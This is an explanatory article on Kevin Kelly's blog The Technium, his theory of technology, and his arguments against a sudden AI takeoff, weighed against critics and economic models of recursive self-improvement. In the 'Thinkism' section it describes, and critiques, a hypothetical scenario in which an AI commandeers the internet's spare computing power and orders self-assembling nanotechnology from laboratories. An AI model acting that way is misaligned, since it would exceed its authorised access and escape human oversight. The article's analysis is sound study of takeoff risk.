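# Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium and its case against a sudden AI takeoff

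## The blog and its theory of technological progress

Kevin Kelly is an American writer and editor who writes about technology and its long-run effects. He was the founding executive editor of Wired, a magazine of digital culture launched in 1993, and before that he edited the Whole Earth Review, a journal of tools and ideas that grew out of the Californian counterculture. He started his blog, *The Technium*, around 2005 as a "book in progress", where he posted drafts of the book's arguments. The book was published in 2010 as *What Technology Wants*, and Kirkus Reviews described it as a compilation of posts from the blog. John Battelle, who worked with Kelly in Wired's early years, wrote in *Kevin Kelly's "What Technology Wants"* that the book took about five years to write.

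Kelly kept the blog going after the book. One of its most widely read posts, "1,000 True Fans" (2008), is advice to artists on earning a living from a small, devoted audience and has little to do with his theory of technology. His best-known essays on AI are "Thinkism" (2008), on why intelligence alone cannot speed up progress, and "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017). Since August 2025 he has also run a newsletter on the publishing platform Substack, where, as Kelly (2026) explains, he tries to post once a week and sometimes reposts an older Technium essay. The blog remains active, and the feed relayed by RSS Parrot's *The Technium* has twelve posts between 29 June and 12 October 2026, most of them about AI or robots.

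### The technium

The blog is named after Kelly's word for technology as a whole. His book defines the technium as "the greater, global, massively interconnected system of technology vibrating around us" (quoted in Early Indications, 2010). The term covers culture and institutions as well as hardware.

Kelly's case for treating technology as one system starts with how inventions depend on one another and change one another's effects. In one of his examples, air-conditioning helped fill the American South with suburbs because the highways were already there; in a society without cars, it would have had other effects. Kelly (2007), in *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, compared a single technology to a species and the technium to the ecosystem in which species shape one another. A large system of interacting parts can have tendencies that none of its parts has, and he argued that the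 technium does. He went further by placing technology at the end of a series of things that build up complexity over time, after galaxies, planets, living things and minds, and by calling it a seventh kingdom of life beside the six that biologists recognise. He noted that technologies, unlike species, almost never go extinct; hobbyists in the United States still chip perhaps a million stone arrowheads a year.

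Few people would dispute that technologies depend on each other and that this dependence limits what can come next. Kelly's claim that technology as a whole has a direction, which continues that of biological evolution, is much more contestable, but the first point doesn't depend on it. In a review of Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* that shares its title, Reagle points out that Kelly himself concedes that his belief in inherent evolutionary progress is unorthodox.

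Simultaneous invention is Kelly's main evidence that the direction of technological progress does not depend on particular people. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. The history of science has many such pairs, and Kelly holds that they are the rule. If several people independently invent the same device once its ingredients exist, then no one of them was necessary, and a rerun of history would produce the device again.

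The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent* separates two senses of "inevitable". In the first, a technology is inevitable if someone will eventually build it. Kelly calls this sense trivial because it covers jetpacks and glow-in-the-dark cats. In the second, a technology is inevitable if it will spread until it dominates its area of life, whatever individuals prefer. Simultaneous invention is good evidence for inevitability in the first sense, much weaker evidence that a technology will spread, and no evidence that its spread will do good.

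Kelly uses the picture phone as his test case. An artist sketched one in 1878, the German post office demonstrated prototypes in 1938, and after the 1964 World's Fair AT&T sold a service that never had more than about 500 subscribers. When Kelly wrote about it some 45 years after the fair, he was using video calls himself but thought they might never become common. They have since become routine, which fits his suggestion that the device had arrived too early. But his theory also allowed for the opposite outcome, so it did not predict either one.

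Critics mainly accuse Kelly of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and people merely adapt. Reagle calls the technium both deterministic and goal-seeking. Kelly answers that three forces shape technology at once. Physics and self-organisation determine its broad forms and their order, so a society must master fire before metalworking, and electricity before global communications. History limits the possibilities further, because past decisions become built into infrastructure. Human choice, individual and collective, determines the character of what remains. In his example, telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. Electrification was also inevitable, but people could choose between alternating and direct current, or between private and non-profit supply, with lasting consequences.

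This answers the crude form of the charge, but it leaves open how to tell in advance which features of a new technology are fixed. As a test, Kelly lists a dozen or so qualities that he believes increase over the long run in both life and technology, including complexity, diversity, specialisation, efficiency, opportunity, beauty and sentience. These are what he means by the things technology "wants". The more of them a technology advances, the more inevitable he considers it.

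The reviewer for American Scientist found the list arbitrary and possibly inconsistent, and asked whether greater complexity really brings efficiency and why we should assume the technium's tendencies are benign. The reviewer at Early Indications judged the core hypothesis untestable. Both objections seem right, and the first strengthens the second, since any test based on an arbitrary list would also be arbitrary. A friendlier critic, in Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (2010), complained that Kelly underrates the power of monopolies and captured regulators to change how technology develops. This matters for the third force, because a choice a few firms make for everyone is not quite the "collective free will" Kelly has in mind. His theory is more useful for looking at the history of technology than for forecasting its future.

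### Protopia

Kelly accepts the common criticism that new technologies create about as many problems as they solve, but he disagrees with the many people who conclude from it that technology is neutral. He argues that each round of problem and solution also leaves people with more options than they had before, and he counts the extra options as a net good.

Kelly calls the resulting future protopia. Haldar's *Technium* quotes an interview in which he called himself "a protopian, not a utopian" and described each year as better than the last by "just a micro amount". He coined the term in 2011 but did not describe it in full until July 2026. In that description, he defines protopia as a world one or two percent better than last year's, with new problems in it, and contrasts it with utopia and dystopia. He considers utopia, a world with its basic problems solved, impossible because problems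 drive invention, and undesirable because one person's ideal is another's prison. He considers dystopia possible but overrated, because there are far more ways to break a thing than to make it work and because collapse makes a better film.

The case rests on compound growth, which can turn a yearly gain too small to notice into a very large one over a few lifetimes. If the stock of good things grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *n* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)ⁿ. At one percent a year it doubles in about 70 years and grows roughly twentyfold in 300, the span over which Kelly thinks the record of progress is clearest. At two percent it doubles in 35 years and grows about 380-fold in 300.

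Kelly also expresses the idea by saying that the world can be 49 percent bad and 51 percent good, and that this thin margin is enough. But the margin is not the same as a growth rate. Suppose a year's events do 51 units of good and 49 of harm. The surplus of two units is 2 percent growth only if everything civilisation has accumulated so far comes to 100 units. If the accumulated stock is 1,000 units, growth is 0.2 percent and doubling takes about 350 years. Nobody has a unit for measuring any of this, so the figures are best read as an illustration of how a small surplus could suffice. They do not show that the surplus exists. To show that, Kelly relies on the historical record of health, longevity, literacy and rights, which is strong evidence about the past.

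It is harder to say whether this carries over. Kelly writes that more powerful inventions bring more powerful problems, and that AI, as the most powerful yet, will bring the greatest problems people have ever had. If benefits and harms both grow while the margin between them stays thin, one bad year can do more damage than it used to. Kelly concedes the most important version of this point, that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding, and that an asteroid strike or a nuclear world war could set civilisation back by ages. At one percent a year, rebuilding after losing half of what people have built would take 70 years, and an unrecoverable loss would end the compounding altogether.

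### The proactionary and precautionary principles

Kelly thinks society should handle inventions whose harms nobody can yet foresee by following the proactionary principle, which means trying a technology, watching it and correcting it in use. He took the idea from Max More, a transhumanist philosopher. It came out of a 2004 online summit held by More's Extropy Institute. According to Strategic Philosophy's *The Proactionary Principle* (2008), the participants saw the precautionary principle as biased towards the status quo.

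In The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle* Kelly gives his own argument. Laboratory tests and forecasts catch the direct effects of an invention, but the worst effects are usually indirect and appear only when a great many people use it. Early critics of the car worried about exploding engines. Pollution, traffic deaths and long commutes came later, and no test on a handful of cars would have revealed them. So a society can never establish in advance that a technology is safe, and it has to go on testing for as long as the technology is in use. Kelly condensed More's ten component principles into five steps:

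1. Anticipation: use every forecasting tool, from models to science fiction, and imagine what happens if everyone has the technology for free.
2. Continuous assessment: keep testing in daily use, and never treat an early approval as final.
3. Prioritisation of risks: put proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, and weigh natural risks and the risks of inaction on the same scale.
4. Rapid restitution: repair and compensate actual harm quickly, and do not penalise merely possible harm.
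5. Redirection: find a harmful technology a better use, since bans only move it elsewhere. His example is DDT, which he would take off the crops and keep for household protection against malaria.

Kelly describes the precautionary principle as the demand that a technology be proved harmless before anyone adopts it. That version is easy to criticize. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) sums up the popular idea as "better safe than sorry" and argues that the principle's strongest forms are incoherent because restrictions carry their own risks, so a rule against all risky steps also rules out the restrictions. But the principle has more careful versions. In the Rio Declaration, adopted at the United Nations' 1992 environment conference, governments agreed only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective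 measures. Farnam Street adds that some harms are slow to show. Proving that a food additive is dangerous can take decades once everyone is eating it, which is why American regulators require the maker to show safety first.

Kelly's version is weakest on irreversible harm. Trial and error works only if someone can still learn from the error, and restitution requires survivors to compensate. His third step also ranks proven threats above hypothetical ones, which puts an unprecedented catastrophe near the bottom of the list because it is hypothetical until it happens. More's own text, *The Proactionary Principle*, is more careful and gives "irreversible or persistent impacts" priority over transient ones. Kelly's five steps have no such clause, although his later concession about nuclear war and asteroids seems to call for one.

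The two camps may be closer on ordinary technologies than either suggests. Holbrook and Briggle argue that the principles are "not all that different" when it comes to making policy. A regulator who licenses a drug in stages and monitors it after release partly follows both. The camps disagree mainly about technologies that might do irreversible damage, and about who should bear the burden of proof before anyone releases them.

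### The bet with Kirkpatrick Sale

Kelly bet money on his optimism long before he had a name for it. In 1995 he interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale for Wired. Sale had just published a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In it he argued that industrial civilisation would collapse within a few decades. Kelly asked for a date. Sale recalls in CounterPunch's *2020* (2019) that he had never thought about one and "blurted out" 2020. Kelly produced a check for $1,000 to bet against the prediction, and Sale matched it from an account that held little more. Bill Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the stakes and later judged the bet.

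Elon University, which keeps a database of early predictions about the internet, preserves the wording. Kelly bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to "a convergence of three disasters". Sale had specified them in the interview:

- an economic collapse that left the dollar, the yen and the mark worthless, many times worse than the Depression;
- rebellion by the poor within rich societies, and by poor nations against rich ones;
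- environmental catastrophe on the scale of an unlivable Australia or Africa.

Patrick ruled on 31 December 2020 in a letter reproduced in *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021). He scored the three disasters separately. He judged the world at least close to environmental disaster, given the fires, floods, melting ice and a record hurricane season, and gave that round to Sale. Kelly clearly won on the economy, because the stock market stood near a record high and the main currencies were sound. Patrick called war between rich and poor a toss-up "with an edge to Kirk" (Sale). He decided the bet in Kelly's favour because Sale needed a "convergence" of all three disasters, and there was no sign of one of them. He called the result "a squeaker" and not much cause for celebration.

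Kelly had argued that the Covid-19 pandemic, the best evidence for Sale, showed how well civilisation could respond, by producing vaccines within a year. He granted that the environmental forecast was half true and admitted that "close" was a poor word to bet on. He then offered Sale double or nothing on a forecast that in 25 years poverty and war between nations would be rare and most energy would be renewable. Sale declined, and at first he also refused to accept that he had lost. In *the two bets*, a critical essay from 2023, Dave Karpf reports that Sale took a year to admit defeat and eventually agreed to send a check to the Long Now Foundation, a group for long-term thinking that Kelly has co-chaired.

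Karpf thinks Patrick read the bet too narrowly. Since Kelly had said he was betting on his optimism, one could ask instead whether the world of 2020 had moved towards his view or Sale's. Karpf would side with Sale on inequality, social stability and the environment. Kelly counters that the poor had become less poor even as the gap widened. Karpf also describes the wager that inspired Kelly's, in which the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper between 1980 and 1990. Simon won, but economists who later reran the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 found that Ehrlich would have won 63 percent of the time. The Sale bet counts against people who expected collapse by a fixed date, but a single wager is rather weak evidence about whether the world improves by one percent a year.

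### Singularity, intelligence explosion and fast takeoff

Sale expected a sharp decline, whereas Kelly's essays on AI are mostly about people who expect progress to accelerate suddenly. Kelly dismisses them in one sentence of his protopia essay: "We don't need a singularity to have a better world." Three terms recur in that debate.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which then designs an even smarter one. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better than them at designing its successor.

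The *singularity* is the supposed point at which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world so much that nobody can foresee what follows. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word this sense, most influentially in a 1993 essay in which he expected humans to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated the exponential growth of computing and predicted the singularity for 2045.

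A *fast takeoff* is a transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, with matching effects on the world, in days to months rather than decades. The term came into use after Good and Vinge wrote, but it describes the speed that many readers inferred from their work. An intelligence explosion could be slow, since each round of improvement might take years. Even a fast one would transform the world quickly only if greater intelligence quickly produced cures, machines and wealth, and Kelly disputes that step in "Thinkism".

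## The argument that thinking alone cannot bring sudden progress

Kelly has made two arguments against a sudden takeoff. In 2006 he argued that charts that seem to show a singularity approaching would look the same at any date. In 2008 he argued that even a smarter-than-human machine would have to wait for the results of its experiments. The 2008 argument matters more, and economists now study a version of it when they ask how fast AI could improve itself.

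### Why the singularity is always near

Kelly's Technium post *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) answers Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. It concerns exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. On an ordinary chart, such growth looks nearly flat for a long time and then steep just before the chart ends, and Kelly noticed that this happens wherever the chart ends.

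A quantity that doubles every year gains half of its final height in the last year shown on a chart. Ten years earlier, it stood at 1/1,024 of that height, which is too low to see. If someone extends the chart by ten years, the old peak shrinks to about a thousandth of the new one, and the steep rise moves to the new edge. Because the steep rise appears wherever the chart ends, it gives no information about the date. Kelly concluded that the singularity is "a phantom that will materialize anytime you observe exponential acceleration retrospectively".

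Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere but denied that this made the singularity an illusion, because smooth growth can still transform things once it passes some absolute level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The curve had the same shape, but the effect on the world was far greater.

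Kurzweil also objected to a chart that Kelly had reproduced. It was Kurzweil's own chart, on which major events in evolution and technology fall along a straight line, but the journalist Kevin Drum had extended it to the present, so that the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", and he was right. Both axes are logarithmic, and the time axis counts years before the present. Its steps run from a million years to 100,000 to 10,000 and never reach zero, so the line can never reach "now". But the objection does little to weaken Kelly's argument, because the yearly doubling supports the same point without the chart.

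The Arpanet reply is more damaging. Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the functions of a human brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he based his date on when computers would pass that level, not on the steepness of a curve. The estimate may be poor, but redrawing the chart does not change the date it gives.

Kelly's argument also applies only to exponential growth. A hyperbolic curve behaves differently:

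x = 1/(k(T − t))

Here *t* is the time, *k* is a constant and *T* is a fixed date. The quantity doubles whenever the time left before *T* halves. With 16 years to go, the next doubling takes eight years, the one after that takes four, then two, then one, and infinitely many doublings fit in before *T*. This date is a property of the curve itself and stays the same however the curve is charted. The feedback is stronger than in an exponential, which grows at a rate proportional to *x*. This curve grows at a rate of *kx*², so doubling *x* quadruples the growth rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion in this sense, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit would have to slow the growth before *T*, but growth could become extremely fast first. Determining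 whether AI progress follows such a curve requires evidence, and Kelly's remark about charts can't settle it.

Kelly also argued that people inside a great transition cannot see it. Language reorganised human life, but he imagines that the first speakers did not notice, and pictures one of them trying to tell his companions around the campfire that they are all talking. He expected life over the next hundred years to feel ordinary while something new took shape. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports a conversation in which Kelly used the language example again and still held that a singularity is visible only in retrospect. Kelly also complained that people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between".

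The analogy with language assumes a slow transition, which is the point in dispute. Language presumably took many generations to develop, so nobody lived through enough of the change to notice it. People would notice a change of similar size that took five years, even if they misjudged what it meant.

### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, dated 29 September 2008 on The Technium, Kelly turned from the shape of the curve to what would happen after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He set the event on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and said "not much" would happen the day after.

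Kelly was arguing against a scenario from the essay "Why Work Toward the Singularity", in which a new AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, learning to predict what shape a newly designed chain of amino acids will take. It then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make proteins. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

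Kelly sees nothing in physics or in the human mind that rules out a machine as smart as people. He thinks a smarter one is probable, and considers it "very possible" that one will emerge by 2045 or long before. He has no doubt that it would speed up science, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would ask. But he rejects what he calls thinkism, the idea that a problem is solved as soon as someone thinks about it smartly enough.

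Kelly argues that thinking cannot produce data that nobody has collected. An AI could read everything ever published about the human body and still not know how cells age, because nobody has done the necessary experiments. Those experiments also take what he calls calendar time. Cells metabolize slowly, so a researcher must wait to see what a treatment does to them. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without building a collider. A treatment for ageing would need many generations of experiments on living organisms before anyone tried it on people.

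The scenario includes some physical work, since laboratories make the proteins and a courier delivers them, but it leaves out failure. The first batch works, and so does the device that assembles from it, so the AI never has to find out what went wrong and order again. Kelly lists "having failures" among the things an intelligence needs besides thought, and this is probably his best point against the two-day timetable.

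The essay's conclusion goes further than its argument. Kelly tells readers that they "can relax" and need not worry about a singularity in their lifetimes. But the fact that experiments take time only rules out instant progress, and doesn't settle whether an AI would need three years or sixty to cure cancer. He also writes that the singularity will never arrive and that people will one day look back and decide it already has, which makes his forecast hard to test.

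Kelly has since reissued the essay in his newsletter. He edited the blog version in November 2025, but the long passages a critic quoted in 2013 match the current wording apart from small corrections.

Kelly restated the argument in 2017 as the last of five points in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, with two additions. One concerns simulation, the obvious way to avoid waiting for real experiments. He argues that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body does, and researchers must check any simpler model against the real thing, which they can't speed up.

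This is true, but a model that leaves out almost everything can still save a great deal of time. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his expectation of rapid change on this. Natural selection tests each design by building it, while people run crude simulations in their heads and, he estimated, solve many problems thousands of times faster. If rough mental models gave humans such an advantage over evolution, better models on faster hardware might give machines a comparable advantage over humans. Kelly accepts that simplified models help researchers pick the most promising paths, so the disagreement is about how many experiments they save.

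Kelly's other addition is to apply the argument to AI itself. An intelligence explosion would require a smart machine to design a smarter one by thinking alone. He replies that inventing new kinds of minds has always taken experiments, data, and trial and error as well as intelligence. If so, each round of AI self-improvement would also need time for experiments.

### How far thought can replace experiment

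*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to "Thinkism", argues that intelligence is scarcer than Kelly allows and that experiments can be compressed further than he allows. Much of its evidence comes from inventions whose parts were available for centuries before anyone put them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century.

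The reply then gives four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more information from each, run many at once, and choose better ones. Automated laboratories could already test 1,536 compounds at once. A smarter researcher might also learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover, though no measurement supports those numbers. Running experiments in parallel has a limit, because a thousand simultaneous trials of an anti-ageing drug take as long as one, and a follow-up can't begin until the first results are in. *Think Twice* is more convincing when it admits that nobody knows how hard these problems would be for a much greater intelligence, which counts against confident forecasts on both sides.

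Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts nearly all of Kelly's premises in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) but arrives at a very different forecast. He rejects the idea of a world transformed in days because "there are real physical and practical limits". His examples closely resemble Kelly's, including that cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that particle physicists lack data more than ideas. He adds chaotic systems that nobody can predict, human laws and habits that slow things down, and the laws of physics. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps with a given task when the other inputs stay fixed, just as one could ask how much more pilots would help an air force that has run out of planes.

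He thinks the returns are high in biology. By his estimate, more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy search. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is a good counterexample to Kelly's claim about reading the literature, because much of what the inventors needed had already been published.

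Amodei, whose company sells AI, guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time. Someone can therefore accept, as he does, that research takes calendar time and still expect upheaval within a decade.

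An example with figures invented for illustration shows how the two positions fit together. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent waiting for experiments. If an AI does the thinking 1,000 times faster, the four years shrink to about a day and a half, but the project still takes six years. That is less than twice as fast overall, as Kelly would predict. If better thinking also makes half of the experiments unnecessary, the project takes about three years. Matching Amodei's tenfold speed-up would mean cutting the experiments from six years to one, and finishing within a week would mean eliminating 99.7 percent of them.

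Once thinking is fast, making it even faster hardly speeds up progress. The pace then depends almost entirely on how many experiments good thinking can replace, which surely differs between fields.

### Experiments in AI research

For a fast takeoff, it matters most whether the need for experiments limits progress in AI research. These experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they require computing power (compute), and a laboratory has a limited supply. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone.

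Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the limit. In their model the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where *K* is compute for research, *L* is the amount of thinking by people or AIs, and *F* combines the two into research effort. The constant θ sets the scale, φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for duplicated work. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can stand in for the other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with plenty of thinkers can manage with little compute, and an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort however many AIs join in. An explosion then requires φ to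 exceed 1 on its own, in which case human researchers alone could have caused one. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 and suggests that compute and researchers substitute easily for each other. But the models also grew. If researchers need experiments near the size of the largest current model, the price of each useful experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ falls to about zero. Extra thinking would then achieve nothing without extra experiments, which is the strongest form of Kelly's position.

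The data do not show which of the two is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI instead used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds a reason to take the bottleneck seriously. Much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from a few innovations that help mainly at large scale, and small experiments might miss those.

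Even a real bottleneck might leave room for a large acceleration. The forum version of Forethought's note considers a case in which compute and thinking are moderately hard to substitute for each other, with σ at about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold at most. With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula gives a ceiling of 2⁵, or 32. A 30-fold speed-up would compress a decade of software progress into four months.

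Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of substitution by asking how strong the whole feedback loop is now. They calculate that progress would accelerate without any added compute or staff if each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the actual effect has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. On those figures the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, but the gap is small and the inputs are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which presents a newer model, leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research. The measurements so far have not settled the question raised by *Thinkism* in favor of either Kelly or his opponents.

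### The record in mathematics and protein science

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it shows what AI can do where Kelly's bottleneck is absent. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is the claim that if a map defined by polynomials can be undone near every point, a single polynomial map can undo it everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. His map, whose formula fits in a social media post, sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it everywhere.

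Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the check "extremely quick" and thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the formula. About 1,300 coefficients must all equal zero, and a general polynomial map of that kind has far fewer numbers to adjust. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents a machine-checked verification dated 20 July, the day it gives for the announcement.

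This is consistent with "Thinkism", which is about cancer, ageing and fusion, but it shows how fast AI can move when testing an idea takes almost no time or effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might accelerate in mathematics, coding and the improvement of algorithms while the wider economy, whose problems are harder to check, lags behind. AI could then improve itself very quickly even if Kelly is right about medicine.

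Protein science is a closer test, because the scenario Kelly mocked began with protein folding. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from Google's DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a natural protein's shape from its sequence, and its creators won a Nobel Prize. Self-assembling nanotechnology did not follow two days later, as it did in the scenario. Amodei points out that AlphaFold did much better than decades of careful physical modelling, and its predictions now often replace months of laboratory work. But DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century, and nobody could have skipped those experiments by thinking harder.

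Designing new proteins is even closer to the scenario. Amodei also cites AlphaProteo, a later DeepMind system that designs proteins to bind to chosen targets. Each design remains a guess until a laboratory makes and tests the protein, so progress depends on how often the guesses are right and how many the laboratory can test at once.

Another calculation, also with invented figures, partly supports both sides. Suppose a device needs five new proteins, and each design works with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. An AI that ordered one design for each protein would get a full working set about once in 100,000 attempts, so the scenario's lucky first delivery would be very unlikely. If it ordered 50 designs for each, it would have at least one working design for every protein about 97 percent of the time, after a single round of tests. Parallel experiments can therefore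 make up for a great deal of imperfect thinking, as *Think Twice* argued. But binding to a target is a much easier test than assembling into a machine or curing a patient, and a drug that binds well must still go through trials that can go no faster than the human body responds.

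## The argument that superhuman AI is a myth

In April 2017 the online magazine Backchannel published Kelly's essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". Kelly also keeps it on The Technium, and Long Now described it as widely shared. In "Thinkism" he had called a smarter-than-human machine probable but argued that it would change little overnight. In the new essay he denied that "smarter than humans" means anything.

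Kelly's audiences most often asked him whether AIs would become so much smarter than people that they would take all the jobs and resources and humans would go extinct. He thought this fear rested on five assumptions that no evidence supported, and in response he made a counter-claim to each.

| What believers assume | What Kelly answers |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
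| People will build AIs with a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either |
| Silicon can hold human intelligence | Cost will limit the imitation of human thinking in other materials |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| Superintelligence could solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

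The last row repeats the argument of "Thinkism". *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly were right on every row, because a machine only needs to outperform people, not resemble them or be unlimited. This logic is sound, but Kelly's counter-claims could still make such a machine less likely or slower to arrive.

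### Whether minds can be ranked

Kelly thinks most people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a mouse near the bottom, a genius near the top and room above for a machine. He compares this to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish below reptiles and humans at the top. Biologists now draw evolution as a disk that spreads outward from the earliest life, with every living species on the rim, because bacteria and humans descend from equally long lines of survivors.

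Kelly argues that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A mind combines many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and memory, in proportions that differ between species. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns. Kelly expects AIs to have their own combinations and to beat people in many dimensions, but he also expects that "no one entity will do all we do better". He notes that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

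An approving response in The New Atlantis adds that dogs can read human voices and faces in ways chimpanzees can't, and crows can use tools in ways dogs can't, so it makes little sense to ask which is smartest. Following the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, it also warns against ranking people's worth by a single number, as eugenicists did when they proposed sterilising people with low test scores, though this warning holds however intelligence works. A postscript concedes that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others, which weakens the case against a single scale more than the response acknowledges.

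The Princeton reply accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that ranking is still possible. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, yet every major league center fielder is far better at it than the reply's author, because each is better at every one of those skills. An example with invented scores shows where Kelly's argument works and where it fails.

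| | Calculation | Memory | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Machine B | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Machine A beats the person at calculation and memory but loses at judgment. It wins 21 to 18 if the scores are simply added, but the person wins 30 to 27 if judgment counts three times as much as the other abilities. As Kelly would say, the result depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Machine B is better than the person at everything, so it wins under any weights. The fact that intelligence has many dimensions therefore doesn't rule out a superhuman AI.

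If intelligence consists of many separate abilities, a machine that beats people at all of them could be harder to build. Suppose there were 20 abilities and a machine had an even chance of beating people at each, independently of the rest. Only about one machine in a million would beat people at all 20. The odds would be far better if machines that were good at one ability tended to be good at the others.

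A reader of the Princeton post replied that everyone knows what skills a center fielder needs, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. This makes it hard to prove that a machine is superhuman, but it doesn't stop anyone from building one. The post concludes that machines will overtake people gradually, one dimension at a time. That seems a better use of Kelly's point, which is a reason to doubt that AI will pass humanity on a single day but leaves open whether it eventually will.

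### Generalists and specialists

Kelly holds that human intelligence looks general only to humans. It evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and he places it in a corner of the space of possible minds. He also cites the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, and concludes that a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. In an interview for *Episode 75* of Voices in AI, he compared the goal of artificial general intelligence to making "a general purpose organism".

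The fullest answer is a post by the blogger Kaura, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepts the maxim but doubts that it protects people, because they are generalists too. An AI could lose to a specialist in every field and still beat humans in all of them. Many human trade-offs also come from biology, and engineers can drop most of these constraints. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a larger brain uses more energy, and nerve cells much smaller than ours would misfire at random. Evolution also selected people for reproducing in social groups rather than for doing science.

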